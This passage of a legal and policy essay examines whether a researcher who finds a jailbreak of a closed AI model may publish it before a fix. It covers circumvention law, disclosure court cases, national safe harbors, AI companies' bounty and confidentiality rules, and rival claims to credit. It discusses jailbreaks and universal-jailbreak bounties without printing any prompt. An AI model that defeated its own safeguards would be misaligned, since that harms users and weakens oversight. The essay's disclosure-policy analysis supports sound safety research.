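Section 1201 also prohibits offering the public a tool designed mainly for circumvention, and the exemptions granted every three years do not lift this ban. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped a hacker magazine from posting a program for decrypting DVDs or knowingly linking to copies of it elsewhere. The court accepted that computer code is speech but thought the order targeted what the program could do rather than what it expressed.

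If the Office is right that jailbreak prompts do not circumvent anything, publishing them should not break this rule either. A researcher who released software to decrypt a model's protected files could be in much the same position as the magazine.

### Three attempts to stop publication

Courts have rarely decided whether researchers may publish a flaw that can still be exploited. Three of the best-known cases concern flaws in cards and keys that were hard or impossible to repair quickly, which makes them useful comparisons for AI. In each case, the company or agency asked for an urgent order before a conference, and no court held a full trial.

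*NXP v. Radboud University* (2008) concerned Dutch researchers who had worked out the secret encryption algorithm in the Mifare Classic, a chip that NXP sold for transit cards and building passes. They did this by studying the cards and their readers. They told NXP and the Dutch government in March 2008 and planned to publish in October. Seven months was too short for a complete fix because NXP could not repair cards that people were already carrying.

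NXP asked a court in Arnhem to forbid publication of the paper, and in July the court refused. The court relied on the right to freedom of expression in the European Convention on Human Rights, which permits restrictions only when there is a pressing need. People who depended on the chip had an interest in knowing about a serious weakness. The court also reasoned that any damage to NXP would come from selling a defective chip, not from the paper. The researchers published on schedule.

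In 2008, three MIT students planned to describe weaknesses in Boston's transit fare cards at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. The Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA) learned about the talk only shortly beforehand and sued, in *MBTA v. Anderson*. On August 9, the day before the talk, a federal judge temporarily ordered the students not to share information that would help people get around the fare system. The MBTA had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) provision about sending code that damages a computer.

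Ten days later another judge let the order lapse and refused to replace it. He found that the provision probably applies to someone who transmits code to a computer, not to someone who gives a talk. This reading helps anyone who publishes a flaw in the United States, because otherwise the main hacking law would cover conference papers as well as hacking. But the ruling was preliminary, came from one trial judge, and did not establish a general right to publish under the First Amendment.

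The students won, but they had already missed the conference. The order also failed to keep the information secret, because the organizers had distributed the slides to attendees and the MBTA had attached the students' confidential report to its public court filings.

The company won in *Volkswagen v. Garcia* (2013). Flavio Garcia, who had also worked on the Mifare research, and two colleagues found weaknesses in Megamos Crypto, a chip that stops a car from starting without the right key. They told the chip's manufacturer in November 2012 and planned to present their paper in August 2013. Volkswagen, which learned of the work after the manufacturer did, asked the High Court in London for an injunction, arguing that the paper would reveal confidential information.

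The team had extracted the secret algorithm from a program available online, which locksmiths and others could use to work with car keys, rather than from the chip itself. The judge thought that the program's makers had probably obtained the algorithm improperly, and that the researchers should have realized this. He weighed academic freedom against the security of millions of cars and granted a temporary injunction. He regarded the argument that the researchers had followed responsible disclosure largely as a justification for something they had already decided to do.

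Volkswagen had been willing to accept a paper without the algorithm, but the researchers wanted to include it. After a settlement, they eventually published the paper in 2015 with one sentence removed.

The source of the researchers' information seems to have mattered more in these cases than how much notice they gave the manufacturer. The MIT students gave the least notice and won, while Garcia's team lost despite giving the chipmaker about nine months. The Radboud researchers had worked out the algorithm from products that anyone could buy, whereas Garcia's team had relied on a program of doubtful origin. Three preliminary decisions from three legal systems are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a fixed waiting period would not by itself protect a researcher from this kind of claim.

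Ines found her jailbreak by typing prompts into her own account, so her position is closer to the Radboud researchers' than to Garcia's. It would be weaker if her paper reproduced a system prompt or relied on a document leaked from the developer. She could then remove the confidential material and publish the rest, which is roughly what Volkswagen proposed. That would be harder if the jailbreak prompt itself were built from the confidential material.

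A temporary order blocking publication is probably a bigger practical risk to a researcher than losing the case. A judge with only a day or two to decide may prefer to grant one, because a published paper can't be made secret again. The delay can also do harm that is hard to reverse. If a rival publishes in the meantime, the researcher could lose credit for finding the vulnerability first.

### National safe harbors

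Some countries have changed their hacking laws to protect researchers who report flaws. These laws can offer more protection than the US charging policy, because a defendant can rely on a statute in court. The table compares two such laws with France's more limited rule and a British proposal.

| Country | What the researcher gets | Main conditions | Does publishing before a fix end the protection? |
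|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, since 2023 | Certain hacking offenses do not apply | Report promptly to the organization and the national cybersecurity agency, do no more than necessary, and intend no harm | Yes, unless the agency agrees to publication |
| Portugal, under a decree of December 2025 | Certain hacking acts are not punishable | Report immediately to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity center, avoid disruption, and seek no profit beyond normal pay | Probably, if the publication reveals data from the testing, which the researcher must keep confidential |
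| France, since 2016 | The cybersecurity agency does not have to report the researcher to prosecutors | Act in good faith and tell only the agency | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Nothing yet under the 2025 proposal | The government said there would be safeguards but did not set them out | Undecided |

Belgium's rule is the clearest. It applies even if the organization has never invited anyone to test its systems, so a company cannot avoid it by refusing to adopt a disclosure policy. Since 2024, the researcher has had to send a short report within 24 hours of finding the flaw and a full one within 72 hours. Ines reported the jailbreak to the developer on the day she found it but did not contact any public agency, so she would not qualify even if she then waited for a fix.

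Portugal's rule could also make it difficult to collect a bounty, because researchers may receive their ordinary professional pay but may not act to profit from the discovery. A salaried tester is in a better position than an independent researcher hoping for a reward from the company. The decree also requires researchers to delete the data they obtained, and to do so within ten days after the flaw is fixed. That deadline suits a software bug with a definite patch better than a jailbreak that the developer has only partially blocked.

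French officials normally have to tell prosecutors about crimes they discover in their work. French law removes that duty when a researcher reports a flaw only to the cybersecurity agency, but it does not grant the researcher immunity, and a company that learns about the testing can still make a criminal complaint.

Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 has no defense for research in the public interest. In December 2025, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a statutory defense for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities. "Share" could mean publishing or only reporting to the vendor, and the defense would help an early discloser only if it covered publishing. Neither version would have helped Garcia, because Volkswagen sued him over confidential information, not hacking.

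These laws were also designed for computer systems in general, and a court might not accept that a jailbreak is the kind of vulnerability they cover. Their geographical reach is limited too, so a Belgian researcher who tests a model on American servers could meet every condition of Belgian law and still be sued in California.

In Belgium, a researcher whose emails to the vendor go unanswered can ask the national agency for permission to publish, so the vendor does not have the final say. Ines has no such option. A report to the agency would also give her a dated record with a neutral office, as a confidential patent application would, but she would still have to wait for the agency's consent before publishing.

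## What do AI companies' own rules allow?

Ines can lose her account without breaking any law. To use the model, she had to accept the developer's terms of service, which probably prohibit attempts to get past its safeguards, and the developer can close her account if it notices a breach. Bounties are also private arrangements, in which the company decides which flaws it pays for and on what conditions, so it can refuse to pay someone who published early even if she had the right to publish.

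Some companies have promised not to use these powers against researchers. Most of the promises cover people who test a system and then report privately, and they do little for someone who publishes before a fix exists.

### Account bans

Longpre and colleagues compared the rules of seven AI companies in early 2024. They found that only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney had an appeals process, and only Google and Inflection gave users any explanation when they enforced their policies. A right to appeal may not help much in practice. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its images plagiarized existing work, without warning or explanation. The artist soon lost hundreds of dollars in subscription fees, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made it harder to open a new account.

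Ines probably broke the terms on March 1, when she first typed the jailbreak. Publishing makes the developer much more likely to notice, because its staff can learn from her paper what to search for and whose account to check. Longpre and colleagues described OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. Where enforcement is lax, a researcher could test a model for months without trouble, then lose her account the week her paper came out. She would struggle to prove that the company was punishing her for the paper, because she had broken its rules.

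Longpre's group also concluded from informal conversations with colleagues that some researchers share findings only with close contacts, or study milder flaws than they otherwise would. The group acknowledged that these conversations left out anyone the rules had already deterred. But the people they talked to were mostly in their own field and had an interest in stronger protection, so the conversations are weak evidence of how common such caution is.

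Researchers can avoid bans by downloading an open-weight model and testing it on their own machines. According to Longpre and colleagues, this was one reason so much of the research used Meta's Llama models. Ines can't do this with the closed model she tested.

### Which companies accept reports about AI?

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Woods and Li (2025) examined how 264 AI vendors handle reports from outsiders. They took the vendors from market research firm Gartner's product lists in nine AI categories. For each vendor, they looked for a reporting policy on bounty platforms, on the vendor's own site, in the standard file that websites use for security contacts, and through web searches.

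The study found no reporting channel at 96 of the 264 vendors (36%), and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. The policies mentioned jailbreaking 11 times, and only three vendors accepted it as an eligible flaw. The study's 27% figure for jailbreaks is based on those 11 mentions. The three vendors are about 1% of the whole sample, although some vendors that never mention jailbreaks may still accept a report of one.

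Vendors were much more willing to accept flaws that cause traditional security damage. All nine policy mentions of improper access to data put it in scope. If Ines's jailbreak also exposed other customers' records, she would have a far better chance of getting paid, and she would do well to describe it as a data exposure in her report.

Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into three profiles.

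| Profile | Vendors (share of 264) | How they treat reports about AI | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 (17%) | State which AI flaws they accept or exclude, or offer a separate channel | Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Silent | 115 (44%) | Accept security reports but do not mention AI in their own policies | Cursor, Samsung, Zoom |
| Restrictive | 103 (39%) | Have no reporting channel (96 vendors) or refuse reports about AI (7 vendors) | Tripadvisor, Nubank |

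Nine of the 46 vendors actively encouraged reports of AI flaws, though Anthropic and Google, both in this group, exclude jailbreaks from their main public bounties. Another 29 added AI to their ordinary bounty rules with little explanation. The remaining eight, which included OpenAI at the time, offered only a separate reporting channel with no reward. Vendors whose policies don't mention AI flaws can still fix them. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had no such mention in its policy but had patched at least one flaw specific to AI.

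The study has less information on publication. Of the policies that mention AI, 56% had a section on disclosure, compared with 50% of the others. So researchers often find no guidance in these policies on when they may publish. Safe harbor clauses appeared in 67% of policies that mention AI, compared with 18% of the others. But Piao and colleagues identified these clauses mainly from section headings, so the figures can't show how much protection a clause gives or whether it covers jailbreaks.

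### Anthropic

Under a policy dated May 7, 2026, Anthropic's public bounty pays for flaws in its infrastructure and code. Anthropic excludes jailbreaks but asks researchers to report them by email. For vulnerabilities in general, researchers must not reveal any details to the public or a third party, or even mention that the flaw exists, until Anthropic confirms in writing.

Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing. It promises to acknowledge a report within three business days, but it sets no date after which the researcher may publish without its consent. If the company never replied, a researcher who followed the policy could never publish. The consent requirement was already in the separate disclosure policy that Anthropic (2026) closed to new reports in May.

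Under its safe harbor, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against a researcher who makes a good-faith effort to follow the policy, but it decides "in our sole determination" whether she has done so. Longpre and colleagues objected to this kind of clause in 2024 and thought removing it was the most important condition of a legal safe harbor. The promise also doesn't mention account bans, so Anthropic could keep it and still close Ines's account.

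It is unclear whether the safe harbor applies to jailbreaks. It protects people who disclose "vulnerabilities" in accordance with the policy, and the policy puts jailbreaks outside the program. If a jailbreak doesn't count as a vulnerability, Anthropic hasn't promised not to sue Ines, but she also doesn't need written confirmation before publishing. It would be awkward for Anthropic to argue that the confidentiality rule applied to her but the safe harbor did not.

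Anthropic's safe harbor also requires a report to be "unconditional" and free of threats, which could cause trouble for anyone who sets a disclosure deadline. Suppose Ines writes that she will publish on May 30 whether or not a fix exists. Most security researchers would regard this as normal practice, but a company could read it as a condition or even a threat, and under this policy Anthropic would have the final say. Yet Anthropic also sets deadlines when it finds bugs in other companies' software.

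A researcher who publishes first could also lose the reward. Anthropic's list of exclusions includes widely publicized flaws that have no patch. The rule is probably aimed at people who read about a flaw in common software and submit it as their own. But it makes no exception for the person who discovered and publicized the flaw, and a priority shield would need to cover that person.

Anthropic does pay for some jailbreaks through separate programs. In 2025, it offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak of a system it had not yet released. A universal jailbreak consistently defeats a model's safeguards across many topics. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that researchers have to sign a non-disclosure agreement for this kind of program.

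### OpenAI

In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public bounty for safety problems that don't qualify as security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). It covers problems such as an attacker hijacking a user's AI agent, but it excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a discrete fix. Ines might meet the first condition but would struggle to meet the second, given OpenAI's view that model safety problems usually can't be fixed directly. The program does accept ways of evading an account ban, so a researcher could be paid for showing how to evade a ban but not for the jailbreak that led to it.

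OpenAI's bug bounty program for abuse and safety risks follows the rules of its security bounty with some additions, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. When the security bounty began, those rules required researchers to keep a vulnerability confidential until OpenAI authorized its release. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that the company aimed to do so within 90 days. A researcher who had heard nothing by day 91 still did not have permission to publish, whereas a disclosure deadline would have allowed it.

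OpenAI (2025) used softer wording in a later policy on CVE numbers, the public identifiers for software flaws. It asks researchers not to publicize details "while we are working on a fix" and offers to agree on a date once it has a solution or sufficient mitigation. Read literally, the request would not apply to a flaw that OpenAI had decided not to fix. However, the policy excludes jailbreaks, so under it OpenAI does not ask Ines to wait or offer her a CVE number. This matters for credit because a CVE record gives the finder of an ordinary software flaw a public entry that others can cite.

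OpenAI's legal protection may go further than Anthropic's. After reading an early draft of the 2024 safe harbor proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research." Longpre and colleagues welcomed the change but found its scope ambiguous. An independent researcher like Ines might not count as academic. Researchers also still had to follow the bounty's confidentiality rules.

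OpenAI pays much more for jailbreaks reported privately. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned its biology bounty, which researchers have to apply to join, into an ongoing program and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. The version announced in April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, had a non-disclosure agreement that covered all prompts, model answers, findings and communications. Without OpenAI's permission, participants could not publish even the general conclusion that the safeguards had failed.

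### Google

Google excludes jailbreaks from the AI bounty program it announced in October 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, the company said it "cares deeply" about jailbreaks but considered a bounty the wrong way to deal with problems in a model's content. It asks people to use the reporting tools inside its products instead. These tools are convenient for an ordinary user who sees a bad answer, but they suit Ines less well because she needs someone to agree on a publication date with her and a record that she reported the flaw first.

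Piao and colleagues quote two further reasons from Google's policies: a jailbreak affects only the session of the user who enters it, and preventing every jailbreak may be "completely infeasible." The first reason is persuasive if the only concern is the safety of Google's other customers, but less so when a jailbreak helps the user harm people who have no Google account.

None of the three companies offers a standing public bounty for an ordinary jailbreak, so Ines usually has no bounty to lose by publishing. The large bounties are in private programs, where researchers agree at the outset not to publish. A grace period that preserved her claim to a bounty would change little unless companies also widened their public programs or loosened their non-disclosure agreements.

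### The argument over confidentiality

OpenAI says it asks researchers to wait because secrecy can protect users until a solution or sufficient mitigation is in place. Anthropic similarly wants to prevent harm to its services, its customers and other people. These are good reasons for a brief delay when engineers can fix a bug, especially because attackers may read a paper before the company's own staff do.

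These rules are harder to apply to jailbreaks, which the companies themselves tend to describe as impossible to fix fully. If a researcher must wait for a fix, she could be silenced for as long as the model is in use. Secrecy may still have some value without a fix, because it keeps a working prompt away from people who could not have found one themselves. That supports withholding the prompt, but it gives much less support to a ban on saying that a jailbreak exists.

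Kendra Albert, a technology lawyer, thinks bounty programs have upset the original bargain behind coordinated disclosure, in which researchers kept quiet for a while and then published. In a 2025 USENIX Security talk, *Everything Old Is New Again*, Albert said that software companies direct reports to bounty platforms and then require confidentiality agreements before they will accept them. Some of these agreements can stop a researcher from ever publishing. The company can then leave the flaw unfixed without facing the threat of publication that used to put pressure on it. Schneier endorsed the argument and said this was the opposite of what the responsible disclosure movement of the early 2000s had wanted.

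A reader of Schneier's blog pointed out that the agreements also stop bounty hunters from comparing their experiences. If a company rejects a report as out of scope, the researcher can't ask others whether it treated them the same way.

Albert's criticism fits the private jailbreak programs best, particularly since Anthropic's agreement covers flaws the company has already resolved. Once a flaw is resolved, the usual reason for secrecy is mostly gone, though a company might still worry that a published technique would help people attack other models. The criticism applies less clearly to the public programs, where Anthropic requires permission to publish but says it supports publication. Outsiders could judge that claim only by Anthropic's record of granting permission.

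Albert wants platforms and companies to ban agreements that require non-disclosure, and told researchers that some existing restrictions are unenforceable. Ignoring an unenforceable clause can still hurt a researcher, because a company can withhold the bounty or reject the researcher's next application without going to court. The ban would help Ines collect a bounty and publish later. But Albert wants to restore the old bargain, including the wait, so the ban would not protect her if she published in mid-April.

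### Promises to protect researchers

Longpre and colleagues began the debate over safe harbors for AI research with a 2024 proposal that places duties on both developers and researchers. A developer would promise not to sue and would waive its terms of service to the extent the research required. If someone else sued a researcher, the developer would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith.

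The authors called this a legal safe harbor. They also proposed a technical one, under which the developer would make reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers' accounts and would not restrict research merely because the results might embarrass it. The developer would also offer a transparent appeals process and restore any account it had closed over good-faith research. In return, researchers would report vulnerabilities promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period, test only the systems in scope, avoid harming users and protect private data.

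It is hard to tell researchers from attackers, since anyone whose account is suspended can claim to have been doing research. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse by them, or that an independent body could review suspensions afterwards. Advance approval would let many people take part, but Longpre and colleagues worried that companies would choose only a few partners and leave out their harsher critics. Review afterwards would suit an independent researcher like Ines better, though she might have no access to the model while she waited for a decision.

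The proposal would protect Ines's full paper only after that period, but she could probably announce earlier that she had found a jailbreak if she withheld the prompt. Anthropic's rule against mentioning that a vulnerability exists is much stricter. But the proposal requires both sides to agree on the period in advance, so if a developer never answers her email, Ines would need its policy to set a default period.

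In 2025, Longpre and 33 co-authors published a broader plan, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which one of the co-authors summarized in a post for Bugcrowd, a bounty platform. The plan combines legal protection, standard reports for AI flaws, and a coordination center that would pass each report to every affected company. Ines could easily need such a center, because a flaw in one model may also affect others, and a developer that receives her email has no obligation to warn its competitors.

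The center would also manage the timing of publication, so the developer would no longer control it alone. Similarly, the Belgian agency can let a researcher publish when the affected organization does not reply. The standard reports would include timestamps, which could help a researcher show that she found a flaw first. But the plan is meant to let companies reduce the risk before the public learns about a flaw. Ines would benefit if she went to the center in March and let it set a date, but the Bugcrowd post's summary of the plan mentions nothing that would help someone who has already published.

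HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research, launched on January 20, 2026, turns part of the 2024 proposal into standard text that companies can adopt. A company that adopts it promises not to take legal action over good-faith research on its own AI systems and to support researchers against third-party claims. The company must also grant "limited exemptions" from restrictive terms of service, which could help a researcher who faces a ban but are weaker than a promise to restore her account.

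Under HackerOne's guidance, a company should not decide on its own whether research was in good faith, and it cannot withdraw the protection retroactively. If the company and the researcher disagree, they should look to best practices and industry standards. Anthropic runs its bounty on HackerOne's platform, but its policy lets Anthropic alone decide whether research was in good faith.

The safe harbor covers testing, including attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and research "ethically disclosed" to the company. The guidance doesn't specify whether publishing before a fix counts as ethical disclosure. If a dispute were judged by industry standards, Ines would have a weak case if she published in mid-April, only six weeks after her report, and a much stronger one if she waited the usual 90 days.

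Adopting HackerOne's AI safe harbor does not change which systems a company's bounty program covers. A company could display the HackerOne badge and still leave its main chatbot outside the program. Companies also have to opt in to the AI safe harbor, whereas HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor for ordinary security research by default in new programs.

HackerOne's announcement does not name any company that has adopted the AI safe harbor. It lists Anthropic, Goldman Sachs and Uber only as customers of its platform. The AI safe harbor field is blank in HackerOne's record of Anthropic's May 2026 bounty policy, which suggests that Anthropic had not adopted the safe harbor for that program by then.

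## Who are the later filers when the finding is a jailbreak?

A promise not to sue Ines or close her account would not stop someone else from taking credit for her jailbreak. In the battery example, Ana only had to worry about Ben publishing the same coating or filing for a patent on it. Ines has at least four possible rivals: another researcher who reports the jailbreak for a bounty, an academic group that publishes it second and collects the citations, the developer, who could fix it without mentioning her, and somebody who patents the defense. A priority shield would help her against some much more than others.

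### Another researcher who claims the bounty

Bounty platforms call a second report of the same flaw a duplicate, and companies usually pay only for the first. Google's *Duplicates*, an older guide for bounty hunters, describes one researcher whose rival had reported the same bug seconds earlier. AI bounties can work the same way. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to get answers to all ten of its biology and chemistry questions, and $10,000 to the first team that managed it with several prompts. It listed smaller awards for partial success but no second prize.

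The order depends on when the developer receives each report, so publishing does not give a researcher a place in it. If Ines had published without telling the developer, a stranger could have read her paper and been the first to report the jailbreak.

Her own paper could also count against her under rules other than Anthropic's exclusion of widely publicized flaws. Bugcrowd's *Introduction to Bug Bounty Duplicates* defines a duplicate as a report of an issue that was "previously known or identified", and Intigriti, another bounty platform, lets companies mark a report as a duplicate if they already knew about the issue. Most companies would probably not reject a report from the paper's author on these grounds, but the wording allows it.

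Ines emailed the developer six weeks before she planned to publish. That helps her only if the bounty program treats an email to the safety address as a report. If it doesn't, she has warned the company privately but has no priority over people who file later.

Companies have a reasonable argument for ranking private reports first, since a bounty pays for a warning that attackers don't have, and a report about something already public is worth less. This is a good reason not to pay someone who only published, but it doesn't justify paying the stranger, who told the company nothing it couldn't have read in the paper.

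Researchers who report privately can also do badly. According to HackerOne's *Duplicate Reports*, a company that closes a report as a duplicate decides whether the second researcher may see the original. If it refuses, she gets only a reference number. Under HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, a company can also turn off disclosure for its program, which bars researchers from publishing any report, even a duplicate, without its agreement. A second finder can therefore end up with no money, no proof that someone else reported the flaw first, and no right to publish, whereas she would have a paper if she had published first.

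### A developer that fixes the flaw without credit

The developer could block Ines's jailbreak and say nothing about where it came from. If she complained, it could say that its staff had found the jailbreak first. This might be true, since she ran her tests on its servers and somebody may have noticed them in the logs before anyone opened her email. Those logs probably contain the best evidence of when she found the jailbreak, but only the developer can read them.

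Bugcrowd's advice to companies is "touch the code or make a change, pay the bug." A company should pay for a report that leads it to change something, provided the flaw is within the program's scope. This principle doesn't help Ines, because the large developers exclude ordinary jailbreaks from their public bounties.

A patent-style grace period would not help Ines much here. It settles disputes between people who each claim to have been first, and a developer that quietly installs a filter makes no such claim. She would need a separate rule requiring companies to name the finder when they act on a finding.

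### Someone who patents the defense

In June 2007, the firm Intellectual Weapons invited researchers to send it software flaws they had told nobody else about. *Patenting Software Security Fixes* quotes the firm's plan to develop a fix with the researcher, obtain patents or other rights over it, and then license or enforce those rights. The company that made the faulty product might therefore have to pay to repair it. Techrights' *Patch Tuesdays lead to patent Mondays* (2007) quotes the firm as also targeting suppliers of intrusion prevention tools, which block attacks on unrepaired products. The researcher would get half the winnings, according to Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that considered the plan an abuse of the patent system.

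The firm wanted flaws in valuable products that would stay on sale for years, because getting a patent took about seven years on average, according to an eWeek report quoted in Overlawyered's *That security patch your product needs?* (2007). It also expected "major battles" over enforcement. One reader of Overlawyered doubted that the patents would survive, since the fix is usually obvious to anyone who knows about the flaw. The seven-year delay would be a bigger problem for a jailbreak, because the developer will probably have retired the model by then. A patent on a general method of blocking jailbreaks could stay useful for longer.

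Ines can largely protect herself from this rival by publishing. If her paper describes a defense, it becomes prior art against anyone who later tries to patent that defense. She could still apply for a US patent on the defense within a year, and this is the only case where the existing patent grace period would apply to her directly. A paper that describes only the jailbreak gives less protection, because a rival could still patent a defense that was not obvious from it. Adding a few paragraphs on possible fixes, even untested ones, would therefore help her.

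### How often do people find the same flaw?

A priority shield matters more if several people are likely to find the same jailbreak. Older research on ordinary software found that it was fairly uncommon for several people to find the same flaw, though the estimates varied a lot.

In 2017, RAND, a US research organization, studied a stockpile of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the vendor. According to CyberScoop, other people had found about 5.7% of them after a year and about 40% after 14 years. RAND's Lillian Ablon reported in a joint talk, *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), that the flaws survived for 6.9 years on average.

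Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted duplicate reports among more than 2,600 vulnerabilities in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. Different people had found the same flaw in 12.7% of cases. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android. The first version of the paper put the overall rate at 15% to 20%, but some of the Chrome duplicates turned out to be automatic entries from Google's testing software or repeat reports by one person. The revised figure is probably higher than RAND's partly because many people were searching the same few popular products, whereas RAND looked at flaws that somebody had kept secret.

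More than 60% of rediscoveries of Chrome and Android vulnerabilities came within a month of the first report. If jailbreaks followed the same pattern, most people who would ever find Ines's jailbreak independently would have found it before she published in mid-April.

AI tools seem to have made duplicate reports much more common. In April 2026, Willison (2026) quoted Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, as saying that cases of two people finding the same bug, which had "never happened before," now occurred daily. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimated that about a third of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing project he works on, were reported more than once. Tom's Hardware's *Standard 90-day vulnerability disclosure policy is likely dead thanks to AI* describes how Himanshu Anand, a security researcher, reported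 a flaw that let people buy expensive items from an online shop for nothing, and learned that ten others had reported it within about six weeks.

The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* now tells people to treat any bug they found with AI help as already public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs around the same time, often on the same day. It still tells them to withhold the code that triggers the bug and mention only that they have it.

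*Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (ROI AI, 2026) questions whether duplicates are so common. ROI AI said it had reported a dozen issues to OpenStack, a cloud computing project, and that the maintainer who started the discussion had not called any of them duplicates. ROI AI has an interest in maintainers taking AI-found bugs seriously, but its point is fair, because Bagnall's figure of a third is one maintainer's rough estimate and Anand's shop is a single case that he published because it surprised him.

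None of these figures covers jailbreaks. People who look for bugs in open-source software can all run similar tools over the same code, while Ines could only type prompts into a closed model and read the answers. But a popular model has a huge number of users, and typing prompts takes much less skill than auditing a kernel, so duplicates are probably not rare.

Most national patent grace periods protect an inventor's priority only against people who copied her. A similar rule for jailbreaks would be almost useless to Ines if independent discoveries are common. If ten people might have found her jailbreak by themselves, she has little chance of proving that a stranger who reported it after her paper appeared had copied her. The broader US model would also protect her against independent finders, but some honest researchers would then lose a bounty because of a paper they had never read.

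### A group that publishes second

Losing a race to publish seems to harm scientists less than they fear. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require them to upload each structure to a database, which keeps it hidden until around the time the paper comes out, usually two to six months later. This let Hill and Stein identify 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which separate teams had finished the same structure without seeing each other's work.

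The team that published second received 21% fewer citations than the winner, or 44% of the two papers' combined total. Journals were only 2.6% less likely to publish its paper. The citation gap shrank to 4% once Hill and Stein controlled for the journal. Citations to a losing scientist's later work fell by 34% for novices and 16% for veterans.

Hill and Stein also surveyed 822 structural biologists, who expected the loser of a race to publish to get 59% fewer citations, almost three times the real penalty. They thought a rival would beat them between submission and publication 27% of the time, when the real figure was about 3%. Fear of losing priority could make researchers more secretive or more hurried than the actual risk justifies, and a clear rule might help just by easing that fear.

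Jailbreak research differs from structural biology in ways that could raise or lower the penalty. A protein has one correct structure, so a second paper adds little beyond confirmation, whereas a second paper on a jailbreak could test more models or explain the weakness better, and readers might reasonably prefer it to the original.

Some biology journals already have rules very much like the grace period in American patent law. The Publication Plan's *Preprints support from EMBO and big biology* (2016) reports that EMBO Press began that year to protect authors against being scooped once they posted a preprint, a public draft that has not been peer reviewed. The protection started on the day of posting, provided they submitted the paper to the journal within four months. EMBO's *New policies on preprints and extended scooping protection* (2021) describes the same four-month period at 17 journals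 that work with its peer review service. If an AI conference adopted this rule, Ines could post her paper on April 15 and submit it by August 15, and reviewers would have to ignore a rival's June paper when judging whether hers was new.

PLOS Biology protects the group that finishes second. Under the policy it announced in *The importance of being second* (2018), that group has six months from the first group's paper or preprint to submit its own, and the editors will still consider it. The editors reasoned that a result is more trustworthy when two independent groups find it. The publisher's current policy, *Complementary Research*, requires the second group to cite and discuss the earlier paper. A rival who was about to finish the same jailbreak study when Ines posted hers would have until October 15 to submit it, but would have to cite and discuss her paper.

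The PLOS argument applies well to jailbreaks, since a second independent finding suggests that attackers could find the flaw too. But conferences could copy these policies much more easily than bounty programs, because they can publish both papers, as journals can, while a company that pays only the first reporter has to choose.

### When are two jailbreaks the same?

A priority rule needs a test for whether a later filer has the same finding as the early discloser. The American patent test would be a bad one to copy, because a rival can get around it with a trivial variation. Two prompts with no words in common may exploit the same weakness. One prompt may also work on two models for different reasons, perhaps because one model never learned to refuse that kind of request and the other has a filter that misses it.

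A rule could compare several things.

| What the rule compares | Two wordings that exploit one weakness | One prompt that works on two models | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact prompt | Two findings | One finding | A rival can reword the prompt and claim a new finding |
| The underlying weakness | One finding | One or two, depending on the cause | Outsiders can't inspect a closed model, and its developer may not know the cause either |
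| The fix | One finding if a single change stops both | Usually two, since each developer makes its own change | No fix exists when an early discloser publishes |
| The safeguard that failed | One finding | Two findings | Unrelated weaknesses with the same result count as one |
| The technique | One finding if the first paper taught the second | One finding | Somebody has to judge how much the first paper taught |

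Bounty platforms mostly identify duplicate reports by comparing fixes. Intigriti tells companies to ask whether the fix for the first report would also have resolved the second. HackerOne's *Detailed Platform Standards* says that a report covered by a fix the company has already planned can count as a duplicate, but that a new way around a finished fix is a new finding. In one of its examples, a company blocks an attack with a filter instead of repairing the code. The researcher gets past the filter, and the company pays a second full bounty.

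This test works fairly well for ordinary software, but with a jailbreak, the developer could decide how many findings there were by choosing how to fix them. If fifty reports came in, a filter broad enough to block them all would reduce them to one finding, while a filter that blocked only the first would leave forty-nine more to pay for. Bugcrowd avoids part of this problem by ignoring filters and asking what change the code needs. But a jailbreak may have no faulty line of code to repair, and a filter may be the only practical fix.

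OpenAI's biology bounty compares results and pays the first person whose prompt gets answers to every question on its list. This test is easy to check and suits a contest. As a general priority rule, it would give the first finder credit for every later way of getting the same answers, so other researchers would have less reason to look for different weaknesses.

The technique is probably the best unit for credit. Ines should have priority over anything a competent reader could produce from her paper with little further thought, including reworded prompts. The fix is a better unit for bounties once one exists, because it reflects what the company gained. Until then, a program could compare techniques and correct the result if the fix later showed that two findings were separate.

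Credit is harder to assign when the prompt also works on a second model. Suppose a stranger finds that Ines's prompt works on a competitor's model, which she never tested, and reports it to the competitor. The report is useful, and the stranger should probably get any bounty, but the paper should credit Ines with the technique. If she had already shown that the prompt worked on both models, she would have a good claim to both bounties.

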